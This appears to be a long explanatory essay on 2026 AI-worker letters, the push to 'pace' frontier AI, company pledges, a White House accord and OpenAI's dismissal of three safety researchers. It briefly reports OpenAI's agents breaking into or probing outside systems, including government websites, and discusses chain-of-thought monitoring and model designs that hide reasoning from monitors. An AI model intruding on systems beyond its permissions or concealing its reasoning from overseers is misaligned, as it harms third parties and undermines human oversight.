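The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI backed the statement, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). Encode AI had co-sponsored California's SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. Le360 described the signatories as "verified". Readers could look up those who gave their names, but for the anonymous ones they saw only an employer and had to trust the organisers' checks. The organisers seem to have known more than they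 published in at least one case, since an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name and they had chosen to print the pseudonym.

The blogger akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62, and the rest came from smaller laboratories and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The total reached 1,273 by 30 July, and Willison recorded 1,324 in early August.

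Several signatories had taken part in earlier disputes. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler had signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter, which Joshua Achiam had publicly called a serious error. All three signed the new statement, which did not cover the question they had disagreed on, whether staff should ever disclose confidential information. Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in November 2023 in support of Sam Altman, signed as OpenAI's chief scientist.

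Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. His figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced, date from slightly later than akrolsmir's.

| Company | Share of staff | Signatures counted | Staff according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

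These percentages are rough. The headcounts come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves, so they can include contractors and former employees who haven't updated theirs, and they omit anyone without one. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if the name also appears in a job title or comment. The estimate for Google is the weakest. Its headcount is far too small to cover all of Google, yet the signatories include a security chief at Google Cloud and a hardware engineer. If Trask compared signatures from all of Google with a headcount of mostly AI staff, the true share is below 1.9 percent both for Google as a whole and for its AI staff.

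Anthropic's figure is more believable, because press reports in November said it had roughly 5,300 employee shareholders. That means about one in ten of its staff had signed within a day, which is a lot for a voluntary statement but far below the 97 percent of OpenAI's staff who signed in November 2023. The shares would probably be higher among researchers, since the totals also include sales, recruitment and administration. Mowshowitz observed that much more than 4 percent of the industry's best-known people had signed.

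### Is it still employee pressure?

Many of those prominent signatories were company leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with several of his co-founders. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Company leaders had also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, but it contained no request to any government.

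Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic connected it with research it had published in June on AI systems that help build their successors. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. On 29 July, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reported.

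About three-quarters of the first day's signatories worked at Anthropic or OpenAI and were supporting a position their employer also held, though some may have signed before they knew their employer would support it. Anyone who saw their own chief executive or chief scientist on the list had little reason to fear punishment for signing. These employees also did not threaten to resign or demand any change in how their own company worked.

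The 62 signatories from Meta are the best evidence of staff disagreeing with the head of their company. On the day the statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for discussions "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported his remarks alongside the signature of Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. A few people at other companies also criticised their employers. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely.

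The anonymous signatories, many of whom worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, are harder to interpret. They may have doubted that their employer's support would last, but they may equally have worried about online abuse, a future employer or their families. Just under a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, compared with nearly half for the right-to-warn letter, which fits the lower risk of signing this time.

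A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in November 2023, and doubted that this one would change US policy. The reader compared it to letters against nuclear weapons by physicists who had built the technology but had little say in how governments used it. Another reader, who sometimes talked to policymakers, disagreed, writing that officials know they do not understand AI well and that credible public signals make it easier for them to justify acting.

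Some signatories hoped to influence one another as much as the government. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every laboratory, and in both China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Google and OpenAI staff had reasoned similarly in February. A company is more willing to discuss a joint delay if it knows that its rivals' chief scientists have publicly said one might be needed, although this does not make it safe for the company to slow down first.

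The July statement is best understood as lobbying by staff and their managers together, with some real dissent at Meta. It might still have given staff leverage later, because an executive who has signed it will find it awkward to oppose the tools it calls for. Mowshowitz warned that this leverage may not last, because researchers will become easier to replace if AI automates their work, which is the development that worried the signatories.

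### Does it understate the danger?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, criticised the statement clause by clause. The statement opens with the claim that AI could help create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares thought this was too weak a description of a technology that some experts give a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation, and others more than 90 percent. If engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once rather than begin by talking about better commutes.

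He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was meant to suit two audiences. The public could take it to mean fixing problems like the breach of Hugging Face, and signatories could take it to mean preventing AI from replacing humanity. He doubted that security measures or oversight would restrain machines that were rapidly improving themselves. He wished the signatories had written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

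Soares nevertheless welcomed the statement as progress, especially its plain warning about automated research. Mowshowitz agreed with many of Soares's complaints but defended the statement. He thought the word "stop" would have lost it many signatures, and that it was deliberately vague so people could sign if they thought society should be ready to act, whatever they thought about the size of the danger or whether it was time to act. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed, shared most of Soares's objections. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, and said that avoiding catastrophe was a more urgent reason to act than realising AI's potential. He still thought the text was close to the best that so many people would sign.

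Mowshowitz's defence is convincing as tactics, but the letter is too vague to show how many AI employees would support a treaty or a six-month halt. The signatures establish only that the people who signed agree with a mild text.

The signatories' views differed widely in their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted to move effort into safety research without slowing research at all. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, called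 for binding regulation immediately. Achiam hoped that any new powers would "not be expansive or excessive".

Only 70 people had commented by the end of the first day, about 6 percent of those who had signed, and people with strong opinions are more likely to comment. The comments therefore show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

### Suspicion of motives

Other critics thought the companies were asking for something they could do themselves. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, according to The Next Web. The standard reply is that any company that stopped alone would lose ground to its competitors.

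Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejected that reply. He argued that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong comparison once the situation is dangerous enough, because continuing is then a bad choice for a company even if its rivals continue. In the two-company example, this would be true if the next model had a substantial chance of killing everyone, including its owners. A company that stopped would also make it easier for others to follow. Irving thought the danger was already that great by August. Mowshowitz did not, though he said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Sinofsky's remark is therefore a fair challenge to signatories who believe the danger is both extreme and close, but it has less force against people like Hadfield, who wanted an option for later.

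The Next Web also reported the suspicion that large companies support safety rules to keep smaller competitors out, and called it "a charge, not a proven motive". The companies had large financial interests at stake. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the existing ranking would benefit the leading company, but it could also hurt that company, whose revenue depends on selling better models. Financial interest alone therefore does not predict which side a company will take.

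The request placed no burden on small companies, since it created no licence, fee or test. Whether pacing protects incumbents will depend on its design. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed partly for this reason, saying that many proposals for a slowdown "concentrate power" and that a mechanism invented in a crisis was sure to be bad. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if the rules applied only to models sold to the public, companies could keep their most capable systems private, beyond independent scrutiny and available to only a few people.

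Makers of open models had a particular reason to be wary, because an effective system for pacing AI development might have to restrict what developers can give away. A model that thousands of people can copy and modify would be much harder to pace than one that runs only in its developer's data centres. A few days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies had published a letter defending open models. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it.

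### China and the fear of international control

The Next Web also quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would hold back if American laboratories did. The signatories had partly answered him by asking for an international effort, because they did not expect any country to slow down alone. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Michael Thiessen of Google said China had indicated that it wanted to cooperate on safety. Two OpenAI employees were more suspicious. Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and insisted that any arrangement stop non-participants from gaining an advantage. Alex Zhao expected coordination among American companies to be feasible, but feared that governments racing each other would accept terrible risks.

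Supporters offered two precedents. Nolan described experts who favour something like nuclear arms control, in which each side limits itself and can inspect the other. Ullas Gargi of Meta pointed to the treaties that protected the ozone layer. Ozone was the easier case because manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals and lose little by switching, whereas a country that gave up its lead in AI might think it was losing wealth and military power. Arms control is a closer comparison, but inspectors can count missiles, while checking how fast a company's software is improving would require methods that do not exist yet. That is a good reason both to start work on them and to doubt that an agreement could come quickly.

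Some opponents objected to international control whether or not China took part. Mowshowitz wrote that many people "cry 'international tyranny'" at even preparing for a deal. He and several supporters replied that companies building uncontrollable AI would also leave ordinary people without a say. The worry still has some basis, because an authority able to stop any company in the world from training a model would have enormous power, and the statement contains no limits on it. But the signatories were asking for research and negotiation, and both could still lead to a design with such limits.

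The signatories were asking a government that had already opposed part of their request. The Trump administration had argued that international governance of AI would weaken the United States against China, according to The Next Web. The signatories also described their request as building on work "already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares criticized that phrase for pretending that matters were under control, but Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House, which had spent two months restricting the release of powerful models. Mowshowitz's explanation is more plausible, since officials find it easier to extend a policy than to reverse one.

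### The September pledges

In August, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the statement in a letter demanding that Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg pause development at once. He wrote that the top scientists at their own companies had called for "a pause button", and quoted the passage about losing control. His demand went well beyond what those scientists had requested.

OpenAI was already slowing some of its work, and Altman had said in July that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, gave a commercial explanation for its caution that August, arguing that customers will not keep buying unreliable products, so a company whose models misbehave has to fix them before going faster.

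In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Amodei (2026), who had also signed the statement, went beyond its request for the option to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave the speed of recent progress as one reason, and added that progress would "still seem fast".

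Amodei also promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems much like an employee's. Altman replied the same day, 12 September. According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments.

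The promise about evaluators is easier to check than the promise to slow down. An outsider can ask whether evaluators have arrived and what they may see, but nobody can easily tell whether a company is improving its models more slowly than it otherwise would have. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the leading company decide how to run it. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing its stock market listing, and he wanted public regulation instead of trust in Amodei.

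The pledges also raised a legal problem that some signatories had foreseen. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI had mentioned antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply. Within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying users of AI products filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI had broken that law by coordinating a slowdown. The lawsuit alone does not show that the companies broke the law, but it strengthens the case for involving the government, because a company that slows down because a law requires it has a much better defence than one that agrees to do so with its rivals.

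Besides making a pledge, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, after disclosures that its AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Both decisions were costly for a company under commercial pressure, though OpenAI could reverse them at any time. On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If the report was accurate, employees who signed a public statement alongside the chief scientist still could not be sure that managers would listen to warnings inside the company.

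There is no good evidence that the July statement caused the pledges or the pause. Anthropic had called for a global pause mechanism in June, and OpenAI first paused training before the statement appeared. New incidents in September gave both companies a separate reason to act. The statement may have made it easier for Altman and Amodei to agree in public, since their senior researchers already had.

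### The White House accord

Earlier in September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company was to introduce strong internal controls, create a team to oversee them, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and have a board committee review the findings.

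Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to "self-police", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. He suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quoted him as saying the companies were "going to be policing each other". The accord's text left open the possibility of making its steps law later. Amodei was more cautious at the White House, saying how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

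The accord brought the US government and the largest companies together, as the July signatories had hoped, but its four steps dealt with a different problem, which was whether companies follow their own controls. Auditors who check this could eventually help with pacing, because countries or companies that agree to slow down will need somebody to verify that they do. However, the steps included no way to set a common speed and no effort to involve other countries. Binding rules made little progress that month, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

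In July, Amodei and his staff had asked the government only to help develop the tools for pacing. By December, the discussion had moved on to what a law should contain. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Amodei's second essay, which proposed principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement.

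## October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The White House accord of 29 September committed OpenAI to hiring an independent auditor. Two days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three people who worked on AI safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request.

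Korbak studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is whether people can monitor a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes out before answering. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, worked on the same problem and had helped investigate the breach. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before helping to run OpenAI's programme on safety cases. The three researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July statement that popularised Wang's term "pacing".

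### OpenAI's account

OpenAI gave only general reasons for the dismissals. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information-handling rules. On 9 October it posted that "a thorough investigation" had led to the dismissals (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

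Later in October, The Wall Street Journal reported what OpenAI had been investigating, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised the findings. In September, The Information had described a design in OpenAI's new Astra model that improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

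OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI's security team found that some of them had messaged him on Signal, reportedly with a setting that deletes messages automatically. The company called the matter a "significant breach of trust".

If the suspicion was right, the company had a strong case for the dismissals. The design of a leading model is very valuable to competitors, and an employer can't check what an employee told an outsider if the messages were automatically deleted. OpenAI also had other reasons to worry about its secrets, including the arrest of one of its engineers, in a separate case, on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

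### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October, each in a post on X and together in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied that they had given The Information its story and wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit models that nobody can monitor. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them.

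Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, the head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its internal rules during the investigation, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

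Balesni said OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been working on a commitment between companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring, which required talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with directors and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

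Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She had authorized access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. By her account, IT did not, and her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without distinguishing them. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

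### The letter of 8 October

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at the company. They also published it and asked OpenAI to share it widely with staff.

They complained mainly about the effect on colleagues. They argued that if conduct that was normal in September could lead to sudden dismissal in October, everyone who remained had to guess what was allowed. An employee who has to guess may avoid even the conversations with outside experts that the company wants. This argument applies even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because colleagues who don't know what those grounds were can't tell which of their own habits might get them fired.

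The first of the letter's three recommendations is that OpenAI keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

The second recommendation is to preserve the ability to monitor advanced models. When a model writes out its reasoning, a person or another AI system may be able to see that it plans to break a rule. A design that moves more of the reasoning into internal calculations leaves the monitor less to read. The three wrote that as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that weaken it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures". But according to *The White House wants AI companies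 to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), two days after he made a statement of this kind, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor. This recommendation is the hardest for OpenAI to follow, because the company might have to give up a technique that makes its models better.

The third request is to protect open discussion between OpenAI's researchers and outside safety groups. The three researchers wanted the company to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns internally and externally, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Written rules would burden OpenAI very little and would also help it, since it could cite them the next time it disciplined somebody.

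The three researchers did not ask for their jobs back, for compensation or for an apology. But their letter is weaker than one from current employees, who risk their jobs by signing and can threaten to leave. The three also had a personal interest in showing that OpenAI had treated them unfairly, and they knew about the mood at the company after their dismissal only from former colleagues. However, they could describe their own dismissals in detail, which nobody still at OpenAI could safely have done for them.

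### What would decide between the accounts

OpenAI and the researchers agree on several facts. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Balesni acknowledges that he shared documents with outsiders, and Wang acknowledges that she opened an executive's email. The two sides disagree about whether the rules allowed the researchers' conduct and why OpenAI dismissed them.

OpenAI's statement that the dismissals were not about "speaking out" may be compatible with what Korbak and Balesni say the company told them. OpenAI may see a conversation with an outside safety group as a matter of handling information, while the researchers see it as safety work.

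OpenAI has not published the "clear policies" or said which of them each person broke. The researchers are the only source for the claims that senior people supported Balesni's work and that IT ignored Wang's request. Korbak and Balesni are the only source for their accounts of the reasons OpenAI gave them.

The Signal chats are the largest gap in the researchers' account. Their letter mentions neither Greenblatt nor Signal, although the security team had reportedly asked about the chats in September. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers said they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak presumably means information he had no permission to share, since METR could not have investigated the breach without non-public information. The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence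 against the researchers, because people who care about security often use that setting as a precaution, and it would also have deleted messages that might have cleared them.

Wang's case would be the easiest to settle. The IT department's records should show when she asked for her access to be removed, and the email system may show how many of the executive's messages she opened. If she opened only one and made a report within minutes, OpenAI's case against her would look very weak. For Korbak, the important documents are OpenAI's agreement with METR and the instructions he had at the time. Balesni's messages to his managers and the directors would show what they had approved, and Greenblatt knows what he received.

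To find out whether the violations were a pretext, an investigator would also need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things but had not campaigned over monitoring. The company holds most of this evidence. It has legitimate reasons not to publish personnel files, including the possibility of a lawsuit, but it could show them to an independent investigator. The public evidence so far does not show either that the three broke clear rules or that OpenAI retaliated against them for their views on safety.

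### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found leaks, though Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what information the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He attributed his dismissal to his memo about OpenAI's weak security. According to Zvi's summary, he took the memo to the board only after OpenAI had failed to respond to it and a major security incident had followed.

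The safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, according to radio station KFGO's online summary of The Wall Street Journal's report. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

In all these cases OpenAI cited misconduct, and the people it accused suspected another motive. The timing alone does not prove them right, because raising objections is part of safety staff's work, and almost any of them who lose their jobs will have objected to something shortly before. It is more troubling that Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni each say OpenAI told them privately that their contact with the board or with outside safety groups was a reason for their dismissal, while publicly it mentioned only mishandled information. None of them has published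 a document confirming this, but three similar accounts from people who left more than two years apart are harder to discount than one.

### Reactions

Forlini described a debate about the dismissals inside OpenAI. The company responded to the letter with its public statement and an internal memo. Wang urged her former colleagues to "take a stand now", warning that others would follow if they did not. No joint letter from serving staff supporting the three appears to have become public by early December. Staff may have been afraid, as the three claimed, or the memo may have persuaded them that the company had good reasons.

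Campaigners saw hypocrisy in the dismissals. One, in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), contrasted Sam Altman's calls to slow down with the alleged firing of "the very people hired to keep us safe". Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, who between them have worked inside a frontier AI company and helped whistleblowers, wrote that OpenAI had policed its safety staff strictly but not its own conduct. They said it disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

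This record is a good reason not to accept OpenAI's explanation on trust. But it does not show what Korbak, Wang and Balesni did with the company's information, and a company that is slow to admit its own failures may still have a real leak to investigate. Turner and colleagues argue more convincingly that under a voluntary system, a company shares only what it wants to. OpenAI chose its investigator and also decided whether its own employee had told that investigator too much.

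On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They expressed concern that OpenAI had dismissed "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside safety group, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

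The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. Constantin reported that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. Casar had complained in a September letter that OpenAI was unwilling to provide information Congress had requested. In the October letter, the lawmakers added that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. Such a letter cannot compel a company to answer, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the October questions.

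On 4 August, before the dismissals, a group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which demanded all records relating to the oversight of its model evaluations and to concerns or complaints about additional safety measures. The inquiry was about the breach, not OpenAI's treatment of its staff, but the records might show whether any of the three researchers had raised objections and how managers responded.

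### Does the law protect talking to an evaluator?

None of the three appears to have filed a public legal claim by early December 2026. Korbak and Balesni, and perhaps Wang, would probably count as covered employees under California's SB 53 because they worked on the risks it addresses. But the law protects only reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues, which excludes reports to METR.

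Suppose Elena, the engineer in the earlier example, had reported the containment flaw she found to METR instead of the attorney general. SB 53 would not clearly protect her, even if her company had hired METR to look for that kind of flaw. Her lawyer could argue that an evaluator hired to investigate stands in for a colleague with authority to investigate. A court might well answer that METR is a separate organisation and cannot order the company to fix anything.

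The three would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI punished them for what they said inside the company. For instance, if Balesni had told a director with authority to act that OpenAI was breaking its published safety plan, California law might protect that report. If he could show that the report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to justify the dismissal in court, probably with the policies and findings it has kept private. But their letter does not describe any such report, and a general disagreement about monitoring would probably not qualify.

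The pending federal bill might not solve the problem either, because it does not list evaluators among the outsiders who may receive a report. Advocates have proposed an amendment to cover evaluators, but it would protect METR's own researchers when they blow the whistle and might not protect an OpenAI employee who confided in them.

Federal labour law might do more for colleagues still at OpenAI. Employees who are not supervisors could have a reasonable claim to protection if they circulated a petition for clear rules on contact with outside groups, because the petition would concern how staff can lose their jobs. The law probably would not protect anyone who gave an outsider the technical details of an unreleased model.

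In 2024, the right-to-warn signatories had asked for an independent organisation where staff could safely raise concerns. METR had the expertise for that role in 2026, but OpenAI had brought it in to investigate an incident and kept the power to decide afterwards which conversations were authorised. A company could remove much of the danger by specifying in its contract with an evaluator what employees may disclose, and by promising not to punish them for disclosing it. None of the four steps in the White House accord protects staff who talk to an auditor.

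## Why some staff letters moved their targets and others did not

Almost every OpenAI employee signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return. Three years later, no joint letter from serving staff appears to have defended the three safety researchers the company had dismissed. Besides how much staff care, a letter's success depends on what they risk by signing and how badly its target needs them. The four main letters differed greatly in both respects, so the contrast need not mean that staff cared about Altman and not about safety.

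| | November 2023 | Right to warn, June 2024 | SB 1047, September 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 747 | 13 | About 120 | 1,324 by early August |
| Share of staff | 97% of OpenAI | Four current OpenAI staff, under 1% | Small, no reliable figure | First-day estimates: Anthropic 9.8%, OpenAI 3.3%, Google 1.9% or less |
| Current or former | Current | 5 current, 8 former | Both | Current |
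| Demand | Directors resign, Altman and Brockman return | Four principles on criticism and disclosure | Governor signs the bill | US government backs work on tools for pacing |
| Threat | Resign and join Microsoft | None | None | None |
| Signatories' money | Signing protected it | Signing risked jobs and future equity sales | Some risk at companies that opposed the bill | Signing risked little, but a slowdown might cost them |
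| Management | Executives for, directors against | OpenAI noncommittal | OpenAI, Google and Meta against the bill, Anthropic mildly for it | Anthropic and OpenAI for, Meta's chief executive hostile to tight controls |
| Result | Altman back and all but one director gone | No immediate concession, but influence on SB 1047 | Veto | Voluntary accord without the tools requested |

Only the November 2023 signatories made a threat and got most of what they wanted within days. But they also had their executives' support and their own money to protect, so comparing the letters can't show how much the threat contributed. A threat to resign over a demand that management opposed would be much more informative, but none of these four letters contained one.

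### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding when something gets worse, which he called exit and voice. A customer who learns that a carmaker sells dangerous cars can exit by buying from another company, or use voice by joining others in pressing the carmaker to build safer cars. Employees can likewise leave or complain, and a complaint may carry more weight if the person making it might otherwise leave.

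*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) uses game theory to work out when citizens' complaints change what a government does. The same reasoning applies to employers. Suppose a company cancels a safety review that Maya, one of its engineers, cares about. The review is worth 1 unit to her, and cancelling it saves the company 1 unit. Keeping Maya is worth 3 units to the company.

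If the engineer complains and the company expects her to leave unless it restores the review, it gives way, because keeping her is worth 3 units and refusing would leave it with 1. If it expects her to stay regardless, it ignores her, because refusing lets it keep both her and the saving, which are worth 4 units together. If she would leave but is worth only half a unit to the company, it lets her go. Her complaint therefore works only if she would rather leave than accept the change and the company values her more than what she is asking it to give up.

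Clark and colleagues also found that people do not complain if leaving is attractive enough. Suppose getting what she asks for is worth 1 unit to Maya, a new job is worth 0.9, and the effort and ill will of complaining would take away 0.3. Even a successful complaint would leave her with only 0.7, so she resigns quietly. A company that punishes its critics makes complaining less attractive, and may lose some of them before hearing their objections.

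In November 2023 OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft, but it was less clear that the directors needed them to stay. Helen Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission implied that the directors could do without the staff. Microsoft's offer to hire them weakened that position, because their work would have continued at Microsoft. Toner testified in 2026 that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. According to California Insider, she added that it "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave together.

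For the letter to work, the directors only had to believe the threat. Some employees later called it a bluff, and Microsoft might have had trouble delivering what it had promised. Sohail said hundreds of Microsoft employees were reportedly furious about the promise to match OpenAI's pay, in a year when Microsoft had frozen salaries and laid off more than 10,000 people. But the directors could not have known whether the threat would be carried out, and waiting to find out would have meant risking the company.

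The later signatories had much less to bargain with. Eight of the thirteen people behind the right-to-warn letter had already left their companies, so they could not threaten to quit, and OpenAI could probably have managed without the four who still worked there. The people who urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047 did not work for him. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that developers might leave California. The warning may not have influenced Newsom, but the state would have lost something if developers had left, and it lost very little by disappointing 120 signatories. The July 2026 signatories also addressed a government that did not employ them.

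How much a company would have to give up also matters. It might refuse to stop development for six months even if people it badly needed were asking, but grant a smaller request to keep them happy. OpenAI gave up little, for example, when it withdrew its non-disparagement terms in May 2024.

### Who signs first

Clark and colleagues left aside the problem of getting a group to act together. This is a large part of the difficulty for a staff letter, because few people want to be the only signatory. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At the threshold, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. He expected teachers without tenure, for instance, to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured teachers.

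Suppose ten employees have thresholds of 0 through 9, where a threshold is the number of signatures an employee needs to see before signing. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. The employee with threshold 1 sees that signature and signs too, which is enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

Now suppose the employee who needed to see one signature needs to see two. The first person still signs, but nobody will sign second, so the letter stops at one signature even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

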